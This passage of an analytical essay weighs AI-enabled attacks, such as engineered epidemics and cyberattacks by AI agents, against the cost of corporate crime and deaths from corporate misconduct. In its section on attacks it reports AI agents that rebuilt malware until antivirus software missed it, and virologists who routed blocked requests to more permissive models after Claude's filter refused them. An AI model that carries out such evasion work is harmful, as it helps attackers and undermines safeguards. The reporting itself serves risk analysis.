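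A later survey produced a much lower estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people about Active Site's trial before they knew its results. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, months after o3 had matched the virologists. They expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

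The two surveys questioned different people, and the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the comparison is rough. Still, the experts in the first survey seem to have given too much weight to a test score. Forecasters in the second survey said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

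Parry and colleagues counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, so not all of this risk comes from attackers. Much of it may be avoidable. The median expert in the first survey put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also guarded against attempts to bypass their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

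### Attacks that have already happened

No such epidemic has happened, but attackers already use AI to break into computers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes criminals using its Claude models for data extortion, North Koreans using them to get and keep remote jobs fraudulently, and a seller of AI-generated ransomware. OODA Loop reported that a single operator in the extortion case attacked at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team said this would previously have needed a team of sophisticated hackers.

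In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out much of the attack themselves. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) notes that the agents also made things up, which limited their usefulness. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this use of AI agents had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals.

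One group in that report, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the software no longer detected it. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

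Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They also don't show what the same people would have achieved without AI. But AISI's tests support the claim that the models can do this kind of work. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

Fraud is a more doubtful case. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests on 14 text-based models, using scenarios such as romance scams and identity theft. It rates 88.5 per cent of the responses as having little practical use to a fraudster. Only 5 to 7 per cent looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from freely downloadable models with weakened or missing safeguards. The tests did not cover fake voices,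 images and video, which many scams now rely on.

Dupont and colleagues read 163 conversations about AI from cybercrime forums in the first seven months of 2025. They found that forum users were increasingly curious about AI but worried about whether the tools worked and were safe to use. Those conversations mostly predate the attacks that Anthropic described, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

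One scam in the September 2026 report is hard to classify as the work of either attackers or a company. A China-based app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who used up paid credits as they chatted. The studio hid features from app-store reviewers, as a criminal gang might, but it also had employees, products and customers.

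The recorded cyberattacks are stronger evidence for the case against attackers than the forecasts are. They also make that case more similar to the one against companies, because the damage comes from many moderate-sized thefts and deceptions. The argument about rare catastrophes still depends mainly on biology, where there is much less evidence of actual misuse.

### Terrorists and states are different threats

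AI helps lone terrorists and governments differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that individuals gain information but still lack practical skill, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. States may gain proportionally less because they can already do so much. A small improvement could still matter more in their hands, since they can combine it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

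Most trials have tested novices, so they provide little evidence about states. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an exception, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift. That trial used Claude 3, which is now several generations old. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents now let experts design and test far more possibilities than before.

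In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his work at OpenAI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) argued that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. He saw a good reason to stop people from freely downloading powerful models if terrorists are the main danger, but thought the conclusion might be the opposite if states are. States will have capable AI anyway, he argued, and open models could help everyone else defend themselves.

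Ngo also proposed grouping terrorists and law-breaking corporations as "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. On that view, a group's size matters more than whether it is a company. Small groups become more dangerous as AI spreads, and large groups do as control of AI becomes concentrated.

Anthropic's biological cases support Ngo's emphasis on states but raise doubts about his claim that states will have the AI they need anyway. The September 2026 report describes five cases, most linked to state-funded research. In one, virologists asked Claude for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, planned for a military research institute. Claude's safety filter blocked the request. The virologists' platform then began sending such requests to other companies' more permissive models,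 and regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. So people with state backing were going to some trouble to reach American models, and the restrictions limited the help they got.

None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. The same research can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

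Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 commentary in Breaking Defense, that AI may help terrorists more with ordinary weapons than with unconventional ones. ISIS has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and offers in-person training. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. In February 2026, a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before the attack.

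Brobst argues that AI could provide uplift because attacks often fail through incompetence and poor planning, which it could correct. The two bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon killed three people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, and Brobst attributes much of that gap to knowledge and logistics. But the Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed in the 1990s from military training, printed manuals and a novel. That information was available long before AI, and very few people used it for attacks. If Brobst is right about what terrorists will do, AI-aided terrorism is more likely than the epidemic scenario suggests but much less destructive, because bombs don't spread from person to person.

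### Who would try?

A biological attack requires intention as well as capability, and few people have ever wanted to start an epidemic. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people, perhaps because a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. One database records only 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. States have the skills to start an epidemic, but it could easily reach their own populations.

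The usual reply is that AI enlarges the group of people who could act on such a wish. Righetti models this effect for attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies the number of people able to make and release a virus by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and the likely death toll.

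Righetti compares a world without further help from AI to one in which AI enables another 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps plan an attack.

| Righetti's estimates for very small groups | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
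| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely than biologists to attempt such an attack. So the risk does not rise quite in proportion to the number of capable people, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expected. But Righetti also assumes that non-biologists would become twice as likely to try, since people more often attempt what they think they can do. That answers part of the objection about intention, since past terrorists may have ignored biology partly because it was too hard.

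Eleven reviewers, including five forecasters with strong records, gave a somewhat lower median estimate of 8,000 deaths a year with AI, with a range from 550 to 250,000. All these figures depend on nobody adding further safeguards. They also depend on AI giving more help than mid-2025 models gave in Active Site's trial, which Righetti also helped to run.

The share of people who would try is the hardest number in the model to improve. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million a year for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and at 0.03 per million for other science and engineering graduates before AI help. Survey answers for the graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. The public record is of little help because police may not publicise plots they stop. It contains about eight incidents involving ricin, a poison, in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti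 that more than ten people a year there intend to use the poison.

On Righetti's figures, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate falls to 1,200 if a tenth as many people would attempt an attack, and rises to 120,000 if ten times as many would.

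## What the cost figures for corporate crime measure

People who regard companies as the larger threat can point to the high cost of white-collar crime. The usual estimate for the United States, $300 billion to $800 billion a year, is not based on a clear method. One worldwide estimate exceeds $5 trillion, but it measures money that employees take from their employers.

Part of the trouble is that the term "white-collar crime" covers more than corporate crime. The sociologist Edwin Sutherland coined it in 1939 and went on to define it as crime that respectable, high-status people commit in their work. Later writers broadened the definition, as Cliff and Desilets (2014) explain in *White Collar Crime*. In 1970 Herbert Edelhertz ignored the offender's status and included personal frauds outside work, betrayals of an employer or client, crimes that further an otherwise legitimate business, and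 con games. Of these, only the crimes that further a legitimate business are corporate crime.

The criminologist Sally Simpson limits her definition to corporate crime in *White Collar Crime*, a talk published by the National Institute of Justice. The definition includes civil and regulatory offences and does not require a guilty verdict, but it excludes crimes against the company, such as embezzlement.

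Totals for white-collar crime may include crimes by external attackers. *The 2010 National Public Survey on White Collar Crime* (Huff, Desilets and Kane, 2010) reports that 24 per cent of American households had experienced such a crime in the previous year. The most common were credit card fraud, misleading prices and unnecessary repairs. A legitimate shop or garage could be responsible for the last two, but credit card fraud is usually the work of criminals.

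Prosecutions are no better as a guide to corporate crime, because few of the people charged with financial crimes run companies. *Regressive White Collar Crime* (2024), a nationwide study of American cases, found that federal prosecutors charge a very large number of people with financial crimes, and that these are disproportionately disadvantaged people accused of low-level offences.

### Fraud by large public companies

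In 2023, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published the most useful estimate of fraud by companies themselves. Courts and regulators see only the frauds that come to light, so the economists first used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate what fraction of all frauds that is.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron, the energy company at the centre of a huge accounting scandal in late 2001. The scandal destroyed Andersen, so its clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors did not want to take on another client like Enron. Journalists and investors also scrutinized any company whose accounts Andersen had approved.

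The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, looking for misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators exposed fraud at 6 per cent of Andersen's former clients and 2 per cent of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients, then another 4 per cent of the other companies had committed fraud without being caught. The normal detection rate would be 2 ÷ 6, or one third.

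In the real data, the rate was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for serious corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for securities-fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for enforcement cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Dyck, Morse and Zingales preferred to combine the two lowest rates, because a new auditor is good at spotting false accounts but may never notice misconduct such as price-fixing. The combined rate was 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45.

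The economists then needed to know how common detected fraud was and how much each fraud cost. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were allegedly committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Earlier research had found that exposure cost a company about 25 per cent of the value of its shares, almost all of it through lost reputation. Other research found that companies with suspicious accounts earned their shareholders 10.9 percentage points a year less than companies with clean accounts. The economists used that gap as the cost of an undetected fraud.

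| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies committing fraud in an average year | 3.4% ÷ 0.33 | about 10% |
| Average loss at each of them | (0.33 × 25%) + (0.67 × 10.9%) | about 16% of its equity value |
| Loss across all public companies | 10% × 15.6% | about 1.6% of total equity value |
| Loss in 2004, when US equities were worth $16 trillion | 1.6% × $16 trillion | $254 billion, before rounding |

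The confidence interval for the total is $189 billion to $347 billion. It seems to reflect uncertainty about the number of frauds but not about the loss from each, since multiplying the interval for the number of frauds (7 to 14 per cent) by a fixed loss of 15.6 per cent gives nearly the same range. The true uncertainty is therefore wider.

The detection rate is the strongest part of the calculation. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures, and the difference between the groups disappeared in 2004 to 2006. The calculation assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, which is surely false, if only because about a quarter of those that changed audit firms kept the same partner, who moved with them. But if any fraud stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is below one third and fraud is more common than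 estimated.

Applying this one-third rate to lawsuits is more debatable, because that rate comes from accounting problems. Using the rate of 0.47 from the lawsuits lowers the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to about 7 per cent. The fraud in these lawsuits is also only alleged, because companies almost always settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

The calculation may also count some losses twice. The 10 per cent is the share of companies committing fraud in a given year, while the 25 per cent is a one-off loss. A company whose fraud lasts two years is counted in both years' totals, although it loses its reputation only once. If every detected fraud lasted two years, spreading each loss over both years would reduce the 2004 total to about $180 billion.

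The larger figure of $830 billion comes from repeating the calculation with share prices from the end of 2021, when the market was worth more than three times as much. A rising stock market therefore increases the estimate even if companies cheat no more than before. The calculation also assumes that companies were still as dishonest in 2021 as they had been around the time of Enron. The share of companies committing a fraud that was later detected had already fallen to 2.3 per cent in 2004 and 2005, and using that rate would reduce the 2021 estimate to about $560 billion. The economists say they cannot tell whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened auditing rules, reduced fraud.

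For a comparison with terrorists, though, the estimate's biggest limitation is that it counts only losses to the fraudulent company's own shareholders. It leaves out losses to lenders, suppliers, customers who paid in advance, and workers who lost their jobs or pensions, as well as unpaid taxes.

The result can be odd. After prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices, its shareholders sued because it had not told them how much of its revenue depended on the scheme. The shareholders' loss counts toward the total, but the money that Sotheby's overcharged its clients does not. The seller of the lethal cleaning product described earlier would count only if it were a public company and its shareholders lost money.

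Other researchers have estimated higher rates of dishonesty. One survey of finance chiefs suggested that 18 per cent of public companies misrepresent their earnings, and one statistical model implied that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts. Many of those manipulations may be minor. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that 41 per cent of large companies commit accounting violations in an average year, but warn that not all of these are severe.

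Journalists have sometimes made larger claims from this kind of research. Transcend Media Service's *The Golden Age of White Collar Crime* (2020) cites a 2017 estimate, apparently from an earlier version of the same work, that fraud by the largest companies cost "Americans" up to $360 billion a year, which the article equates to about two decades of street crime. That comparison treats a fall in a company's share price as the same kind of loss as the value of a stolen car, which it is not.

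### The fraud examiners' 5 per cent

The worldwide figure comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000. A few very large cases raised the average to $1,457,000, and the losses totalled just over $3.4 billion.

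These real cases can show an employer how staff might steal. In 90 per cent of them, someone took or misused the employer's assets. ACFE defines occupational fraud as deliberately misusing one's employer's resources for personal enrichment, so the study counts crimes against firms and cannot support a claim about crimes by firms.

In data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the category closest to corporate crime is financial-statement fraud, which appeared in 6 per cent of cases and had a median loss of $1 million. Managers often falsify accounts to deceive investors on the company's behalf, but ACFE still treats the company as the victim.

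ACFE also asked the examiners what share of revenue a typical organisation loses to fraud, and they said 5 per cent. It applied that share to the world's economic output in 2024, about $111 trillion, to get more than $5.5 trillion. That is about 1,600 times the $3.4 billion lost in the cases it studied. ACFE acknowledges that those cases are not "the full universe" of occupational fraud, and the real total must be much higher. But the 5 per cent is the examiners' opinion, and it may be too high because they work at organisations where somebody suspects fraud.

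That opinion has hardly changed, while the dollar figure has risen sharply. Accounting Today's *ACFE report details mass scope of occupational fraud* notes that the examiners said 6 per cent in both 1996 and 2002, and that economic growth alone added about $200 billion to the estimated loss. In 2008 they said 7 per cent, or about $994 billion for the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Occupational Fraud Costing U.S. Organizations 7% of Revenues, Examiners Report* (2008). The extra percentage point accounted for $142 billion of that. A table in Anchin's *2024 ACFE Occupational Fraud Report* (2024) shows 5 per cent in every edition from 2012 to 2024, while the estimated worldwide loss grew from $3.5 trillion to $5 trillion.

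The multiplication also wrongly treats economic output as if it were revenue. If a mill sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, the two businesses have $4 of revenue, but the loaf adds only $3 to output. Correcting this error would raise the examiners' estimate, so their figure is not simply an exaggeration, but it is too rough to show even how much companies lose to their own staff.

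### Where the range of $300 billion to $800 billion comes from

The American range appears in *Big Dirty Money*, a 2020 book by the law professor Jennifer Taub. Publishers Weekly's review of the book traces the range to FBI statistics. The review in Kirkus Reviews quotes Taub's sentence and the figure of about $16 billion a year for street crime. The Washington Informer later repeated both numbers and credited them to an unnamed "new report".

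The lower number does appear on an archived page from the FBI's San Francisco office. *White Collar Crime Program* gives "more than $300 billion annually" as a conservative estimate, but gives no source or method for it.

Huff, Desilets and Kane give an older version of the range, $300 billion to $660 billion, and attribute it to the FBI and ACFE together, but their endnote cites only ACFE's 2004 report. ACFE reached $660 billion by taking 6 per cent of a US economy worth just under $11 trillion, because fraud examiners thought organisations lost 6 per cent of revenue to occupational fraud (Insurance Journal, 2004). The losses in the cases they had studied came to $761 million (Journal of Accountancy, 2004).

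So the top figure in the older range was an opinion about theft from employers, which later writers used as an estimate of white-collar crime in general. The origin of the $800 billion figure is unclear. The range is therefore weak evidence of what corporate crime costs, though the actual cost could still be high.

Adding up estimates for individual crimes has not produced a firmer answer. Helmkamp, Townsend and Sundra, in *How Much Does White Collar Crime Cost?*, put the total at $426 billion to $1.7 trillion a year. Their list includes corporate tax fraud and corporate financial crime, but also employee theft, cargo theft, cheque fraud, counterfeiting and coupon fraud. Companies are the usual victims of many of these crimes.

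Estimates for single crimes can differ just as widely. The Office for Victims of Crime's *National Crime Victims' Rights Week* (2004), a US government fact sheet, put employee theft at $20 billion to $90 billion a year, or up to $240 billion with stolen intellectual property included. ACFE's figure for occupational fraud, a somewhat broader category, was $660 billion that year. The fact sheet also put securities and commodities fraud at about $40 billion, less than a sixth of what Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate for 2004.

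Estimates of health care fraud may come closest to measuring how much firms take by cheating outsiders. Huff and colleagues cite an FBI estimate that fraud takes 3 to 10 per cent of American health spending, or between $68 billion and $226 billion in 2007. Hospitals and clinics can inflate their bills, but patients and criminal gangs also defraud insurers, so the figure doesn't measure corporate fraud alone. It is also a guessed percentage of a very large total.

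### Transfers and net losses

Even a reliable total would not settle whether stolen money counts as a loss to society. If a company tricks a customer into paying $100 for a worthless service, the customer is $100 poorer and the company is $100 richer, which economists call a transfer. The net loss to society is whatever the fraud uses up or prevents, such as the time spent on deceiving the customer and handling the complaint, the cost of lawyers and guards, and the purchases that wary customers no longer make from honest sellers. An injury is different because nobody gains the health that the victim loses.

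*The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (Anderson, 2021) estimates that all crime costs the country $4.71 trillion to $5.76 trillion a year if transfers from victims to criminals count, and $2.86 trillion to $3.92 trillion if they don't. Both estimates include police and courts, victims' losses, private security, fear, and time spent avoiding crime or recovering from it. Neither gives a separate total for companies.

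Readers can easily confuse the versions of the estimate. A 2024 paper from the Aspen Economic Strategy Group puts the cost of crime at $4.7 trillion to $5.8 trillion. This is evidently Anderson's higher range, but the passage doesn't mention transfers. The paper also describes the range as excluding indirect costs, which Anderson includes.

In the earlier comparison, fraud would match the cost of an engineered epidemic in two decades only if every dollar taken were a net loss. If 70 per cent (an invented figure) were transfers, it would take about 70 years.

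Transfers still matter, because the victim of a fraud did not agree to it, and losing $1,000 may hurt a poor pensioner far more than gaining it helps a shareholder. Corporate misuse by definition harms others for the firm's gain, so excluding transfers would leave out much of what its critics object to. Victims' losses measure how much companies take from other people, while net losses measure how much worse off everyone is in total. Net losses are the fairer comparison with deaths from an attack.

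The losses that Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate include both transfers to other companies and destroyed value. When customers leave a disgraced company for its rivals, the rivals gain much of what its shareholders lose. But covering up a fraud can destroy value, as when the Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost it another $300 million.

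The $16 billion figure for street crime, often compared with the cost of corporate crime, is roughly the value of property that victims report stolen. It leaves out fear, injury and the cost of police, and it dates from 2020 or earlier. *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) included much more and put the cost of personal and property crime at $2.6 trillion, of which $620 billion was monetary and the rest lost quality of life. That total covered more than 120 million crimes, 24 million of them violent, according to *New research examines the cost of crime in the U.S.* (Curran, 2021).

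The monetary costs of street crime alone fall within the $300 billion to $800 billion range for white-collar crime. The claim that white-collar crime costs many times as much as street crime therefore depends on measuring white-collar crime more broadly than street crime.

Mark Cohen, one of the economists behind the $2.6 trillion estimate, has also worked on another method, which asks people how much they would pay to reduce crime. Suppose that 100 million households would each pay $50 a year for a programme that prevented 100,000 frauds. Together they would pay $5 billion, so they value preventing each fraud at $50,000, even if the average victim loses only $2,000. (These figures are invented too.)

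Such surveys can include fear and loss of trust, which don't appear in financial records. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and they may have little idea how often companies cheat them. The surveys also don't measure how much the offender gained, so they can't separate transfers from net losses.

### What the totals leave out

*How Much Does Crime Cost?* (2017), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that researchers have no common method and have estimated the total cost of all crime at anywhere from $690 billion to $3.41 trillion a year. It also found that data on white-collar crime are much less complete than data on violence and theft. Sanchez points out in *Street Crime, Corporate Crime, and White-Collar Crime* that the Justice Department publishes an annual report on street crime but none on corporate crime. As a result, Americans can find little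 official information about price-fixing or pollution.

The omissions are a serious problem for comparing companies with attackers. Helmkamp and colleagues' long list leaves out pollution, workplace injuries, dangerous products, price-fixing and wage theft, in which an employer pays less than the law requires. Some of these transfer money from one party to another, but others cause illness and injury. The total also excludes lawful harm, because it counts only crime.

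Even where a company has clearly lost money, experts disagree about how much of the loss to blame on fraud. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, failed at a cost of at least $130 billion. Many economists blamed risky but legal investments by owners who knew that the government insured the deposits. The criminologist Henry Pontell cites government reports that fraud was central to 70 to 80 per cent of the failures.

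If a fifth of a lender's loans are fraudulent and the losses on them are enough to bankrupt it, fraud could be counted as a fifth of the cost of the failure or as all of it. Some regulators told Pontell's team that fraud explained the entire cost of the crisis once indirect costs were included. The usual evidence may not show how much fraud contributed, since a skilled fraudster tries to make the loss look like ordinary bad business.

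The figures therefore give no reliable minimum or maximum for the cost of the harm that firms do to outsiders. The table shows what each figure can be used for.

| Figure | Whom it counts as the victim | Method | What it can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by US public companies: $254 billion in 2004, or $830 billion at 2021 share prices | The fraudulent companies' own shareholders | Detected frauds scaled up by a detection rate, then multiplied by the average loss in share value | Judging how common corporate fraud is and what it costs investors |
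| Occupational fraud worldwide: $5.5 trillion a year | Employers | Examiners' opinion of the share of revenue lost, multiplied by world output | Very little; the 2,402 cases behind it help employers prevent theft |
| US white-collar crime: $300 billion to $800 billion a year | Unclear | An unexplained FBI figure at the lower end and an untraced one at the upper end | Nothing that requires a reliable number |
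| US white-collar crime: $426 billion to $1.7 trillion a year | Companies, consumers, insurers and governments | Adding up published estimates for separate crimes | Seeing how many different crimes the term covers |
| All US crime: $2.86 trillion to $3.92 trillion a year, without transfers | Society as a whole | Adding direct and indirect costs, then removing transfers | Judging the total burden of crime, but not the share due to companies |
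| US personal and property crime: $2.6 trillion in 2017 | Mainly individual victims | Number of crimes multiplied by the cost of each, including lost quality of life | A fairer comparison for broad estimates of white-collar crime |
| US street-level property crime: about $16 billion a year | Owners of stolen property | Value of property reported stolen | Tracking reported theft, but not the full cost of street crime |

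## Deaths from corporate misconduct and from deliberate attacks

Deaths are easier to compare than dollars, because some dollar losses only move money from one party to another. But researchers count deaths from attacks and deaths from corporate misconduct differently. Terrorism databases add up the deaths in reported attacks. The victims of corporate harm often can't be identified, so epidemiologists estimate how many deaths from cancer or heart disease would not have happened without a certain exposure.

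The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* records 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2025, the lowest number in data going back to 2007. The World Health Organization estimates that workplace asbestos alone kills more than 200,000 people a year. The strength of this comparison depends on how many of the deaths linked to companies result from misconduct, and on whether past attacks are a good guide to what attackers can do.

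### Companies that knew of the danger

Leaded petrol is among the best-documented cases. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. Lead was already well known to be poisonous. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes private warnings to the company from scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale, and from a chemist who called the additive "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, General Motors' Thomas Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. By the end of 1924, workers who made the additive had begun to hallucinate, and more than a dozen had died.

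General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded petrol on animals. General Motors and its partners had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive, and Needleman and Gee explain in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Ethyl had the right to approve the bureau's drafts. Ethyl also had the bureau write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for long-term research, which the Public Health Service never carried out. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive.

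The companies also misled people about the alternatives. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with alcohol, and praised the fuel's "tremendous advantages". But in April 1925 he told chemists that lead was the only material available. About two dozen other industrial countries were already using additives other than lead, mostly alcohol. Alcohol was much more expensive. Midgley thought that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, whereas a penny's worth of lead could treat a gallon of petrol.

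The United States first limited lead in petrol to protect health in December 1973, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) by Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the limit. American sales of leaded petrol had ended by 1986. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021 (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021), 99 years after the first warnings.

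The death toll from lead is much less certain than the history. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that the Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project that estimates causes of death, attributed about 0.9 million deaths in 2019 to lead. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, estimated 5.5 million for the same year. The difference between the estimates is more than 800 times the number of people terrorists killed in 2025.

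WHO (2026) now uses an estimate of 3.5 million deaths a year from lead exposure. According to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*, the study behind it followed more than 42,000 American adults and found that lead damages the heart in several ways, while earlier work had considered only blood pressure. The study did not separate leaded petrol from paint, water pipes or battery recycling, though past use of leaded petrol explains much of the long-term burden. UNEP, which led the campaign against leaded petrol, says that banning it prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. This is the most useful figure for petrol alone, but it counts deaths prevented by a ban, so we can't calculate the total death toll by multiplying it by the roughly 100 years that leaded petrol was sold.

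Asbestos manufacturers also interfered with research. Needleman and Gee write that the companies had "cancer" replaced with "tumour" or "malignancy" in early studies of their workers. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, which made it easier for the companies to stay silent. Britain completed its ban in 1999, but *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports around 5,000 deaths a year.

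Asbestos killed 233,710 people worldwide in 2023, according to the occupational health researcher Takala (2025). Seventy countries have banned it. India, which has not, used 482,000 tonnes in 2023, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Global Asbestos Snapshot August 2025* (2025).

Tobacco has killed far more people. By the early 1950s, research in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. American tobacco companies responded in 1954 with newspaper advertisements that disputed the evidence and promised to put customers' health first. In 1969 an executive at one of them wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) puts the worldwide toll at 9 million deaths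 a year. Warnings, taxes and smoking bans have reduced smoking in many countries, but cigarettes remain legal almost everywhere.

The prescription opioid case unfolded faster. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that it carried little risk of addiction. A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading them, and Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. The US government counted nearly 280,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2021 from overdoses involving prescription opioids. That total covers every manufacturer, and many of the dead had also taken other drugs, so Purdue's share is unknown. Unlike asbestos dust, opioids also helped many patients by relieving severe pain.

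A company can also kill thousands of people in one night. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,800 to more than 15,000, depending partly on how many later deaths they include. In 1982, inspectors from the American parent company had reported serious safety problems at the plant. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. An Indian court convicted former managers of the Indian subsidiary of negligence in 2010, more than 25 years after the leak.

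### How many of these deaths are due to misconduct?

Some public-health researchers attribute a much larger toll to companies. Gilmore and colleagues estimate in *The Lancet* that tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels cause 19 million deaths a year, or 34 per cent of all deaths. Working conditions and other commercial practices add about 1.2 million more.

The paper also gives a higher total of 33 million, or 58 per cent of all deaths, which is hard to defend. It includes 11 million deaths from all unhealthy diets, although some people eat badly without buying much processed food. It also includes more than 10 million from air pollution caused by fossil fuels, but *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes only 7.9 million to air pollution from every source. Adding the categories may also count some people twice. If a smoker with a poor diet dies of a heart attack that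 either quitting or eating better would have prevented, the death can appear under both tobacco and diet.

*Commercial Determinants of Noncommunicable Diseases in the WHO European Region* (Eckhardt, 2024) gives a more detailed breakdown for the region's 53 countries. The total is 2.7 million deaths in 2021, or 24.5 per cent of all deaths there.

| Cause | Deaths in 2021 | Why this is not a count of misconduct |
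|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1,151,575 | The sale is lawful, and most smokers now know the risk |
| Air pollution from fossil fuels | 578,908 | Households and drivers burn the fuel, and governments permit it |
| Alcohol | 426,857 | The sale is lawful, and people drank long before modern companies existed |
| Salt, processed meat, sugary drinks and trans fats | 391,139 | It includes salt that people add to their own food |
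| Hazards at work | 174,732 | It includes risks that employers did not know about or conceal |

Only the last row, about 6 per cent of the total, concerns how companies treat people rather than what they sell. The equivalent share in the *Lancet* paper is also about 6 per cent. Misconduct certainly contributed to deaths in the other rows, above all tobacco, but neither publication measures how much. Neither subtracts any benefits, though the fossil fuels that pollute the air also heat homes and power hospitals.

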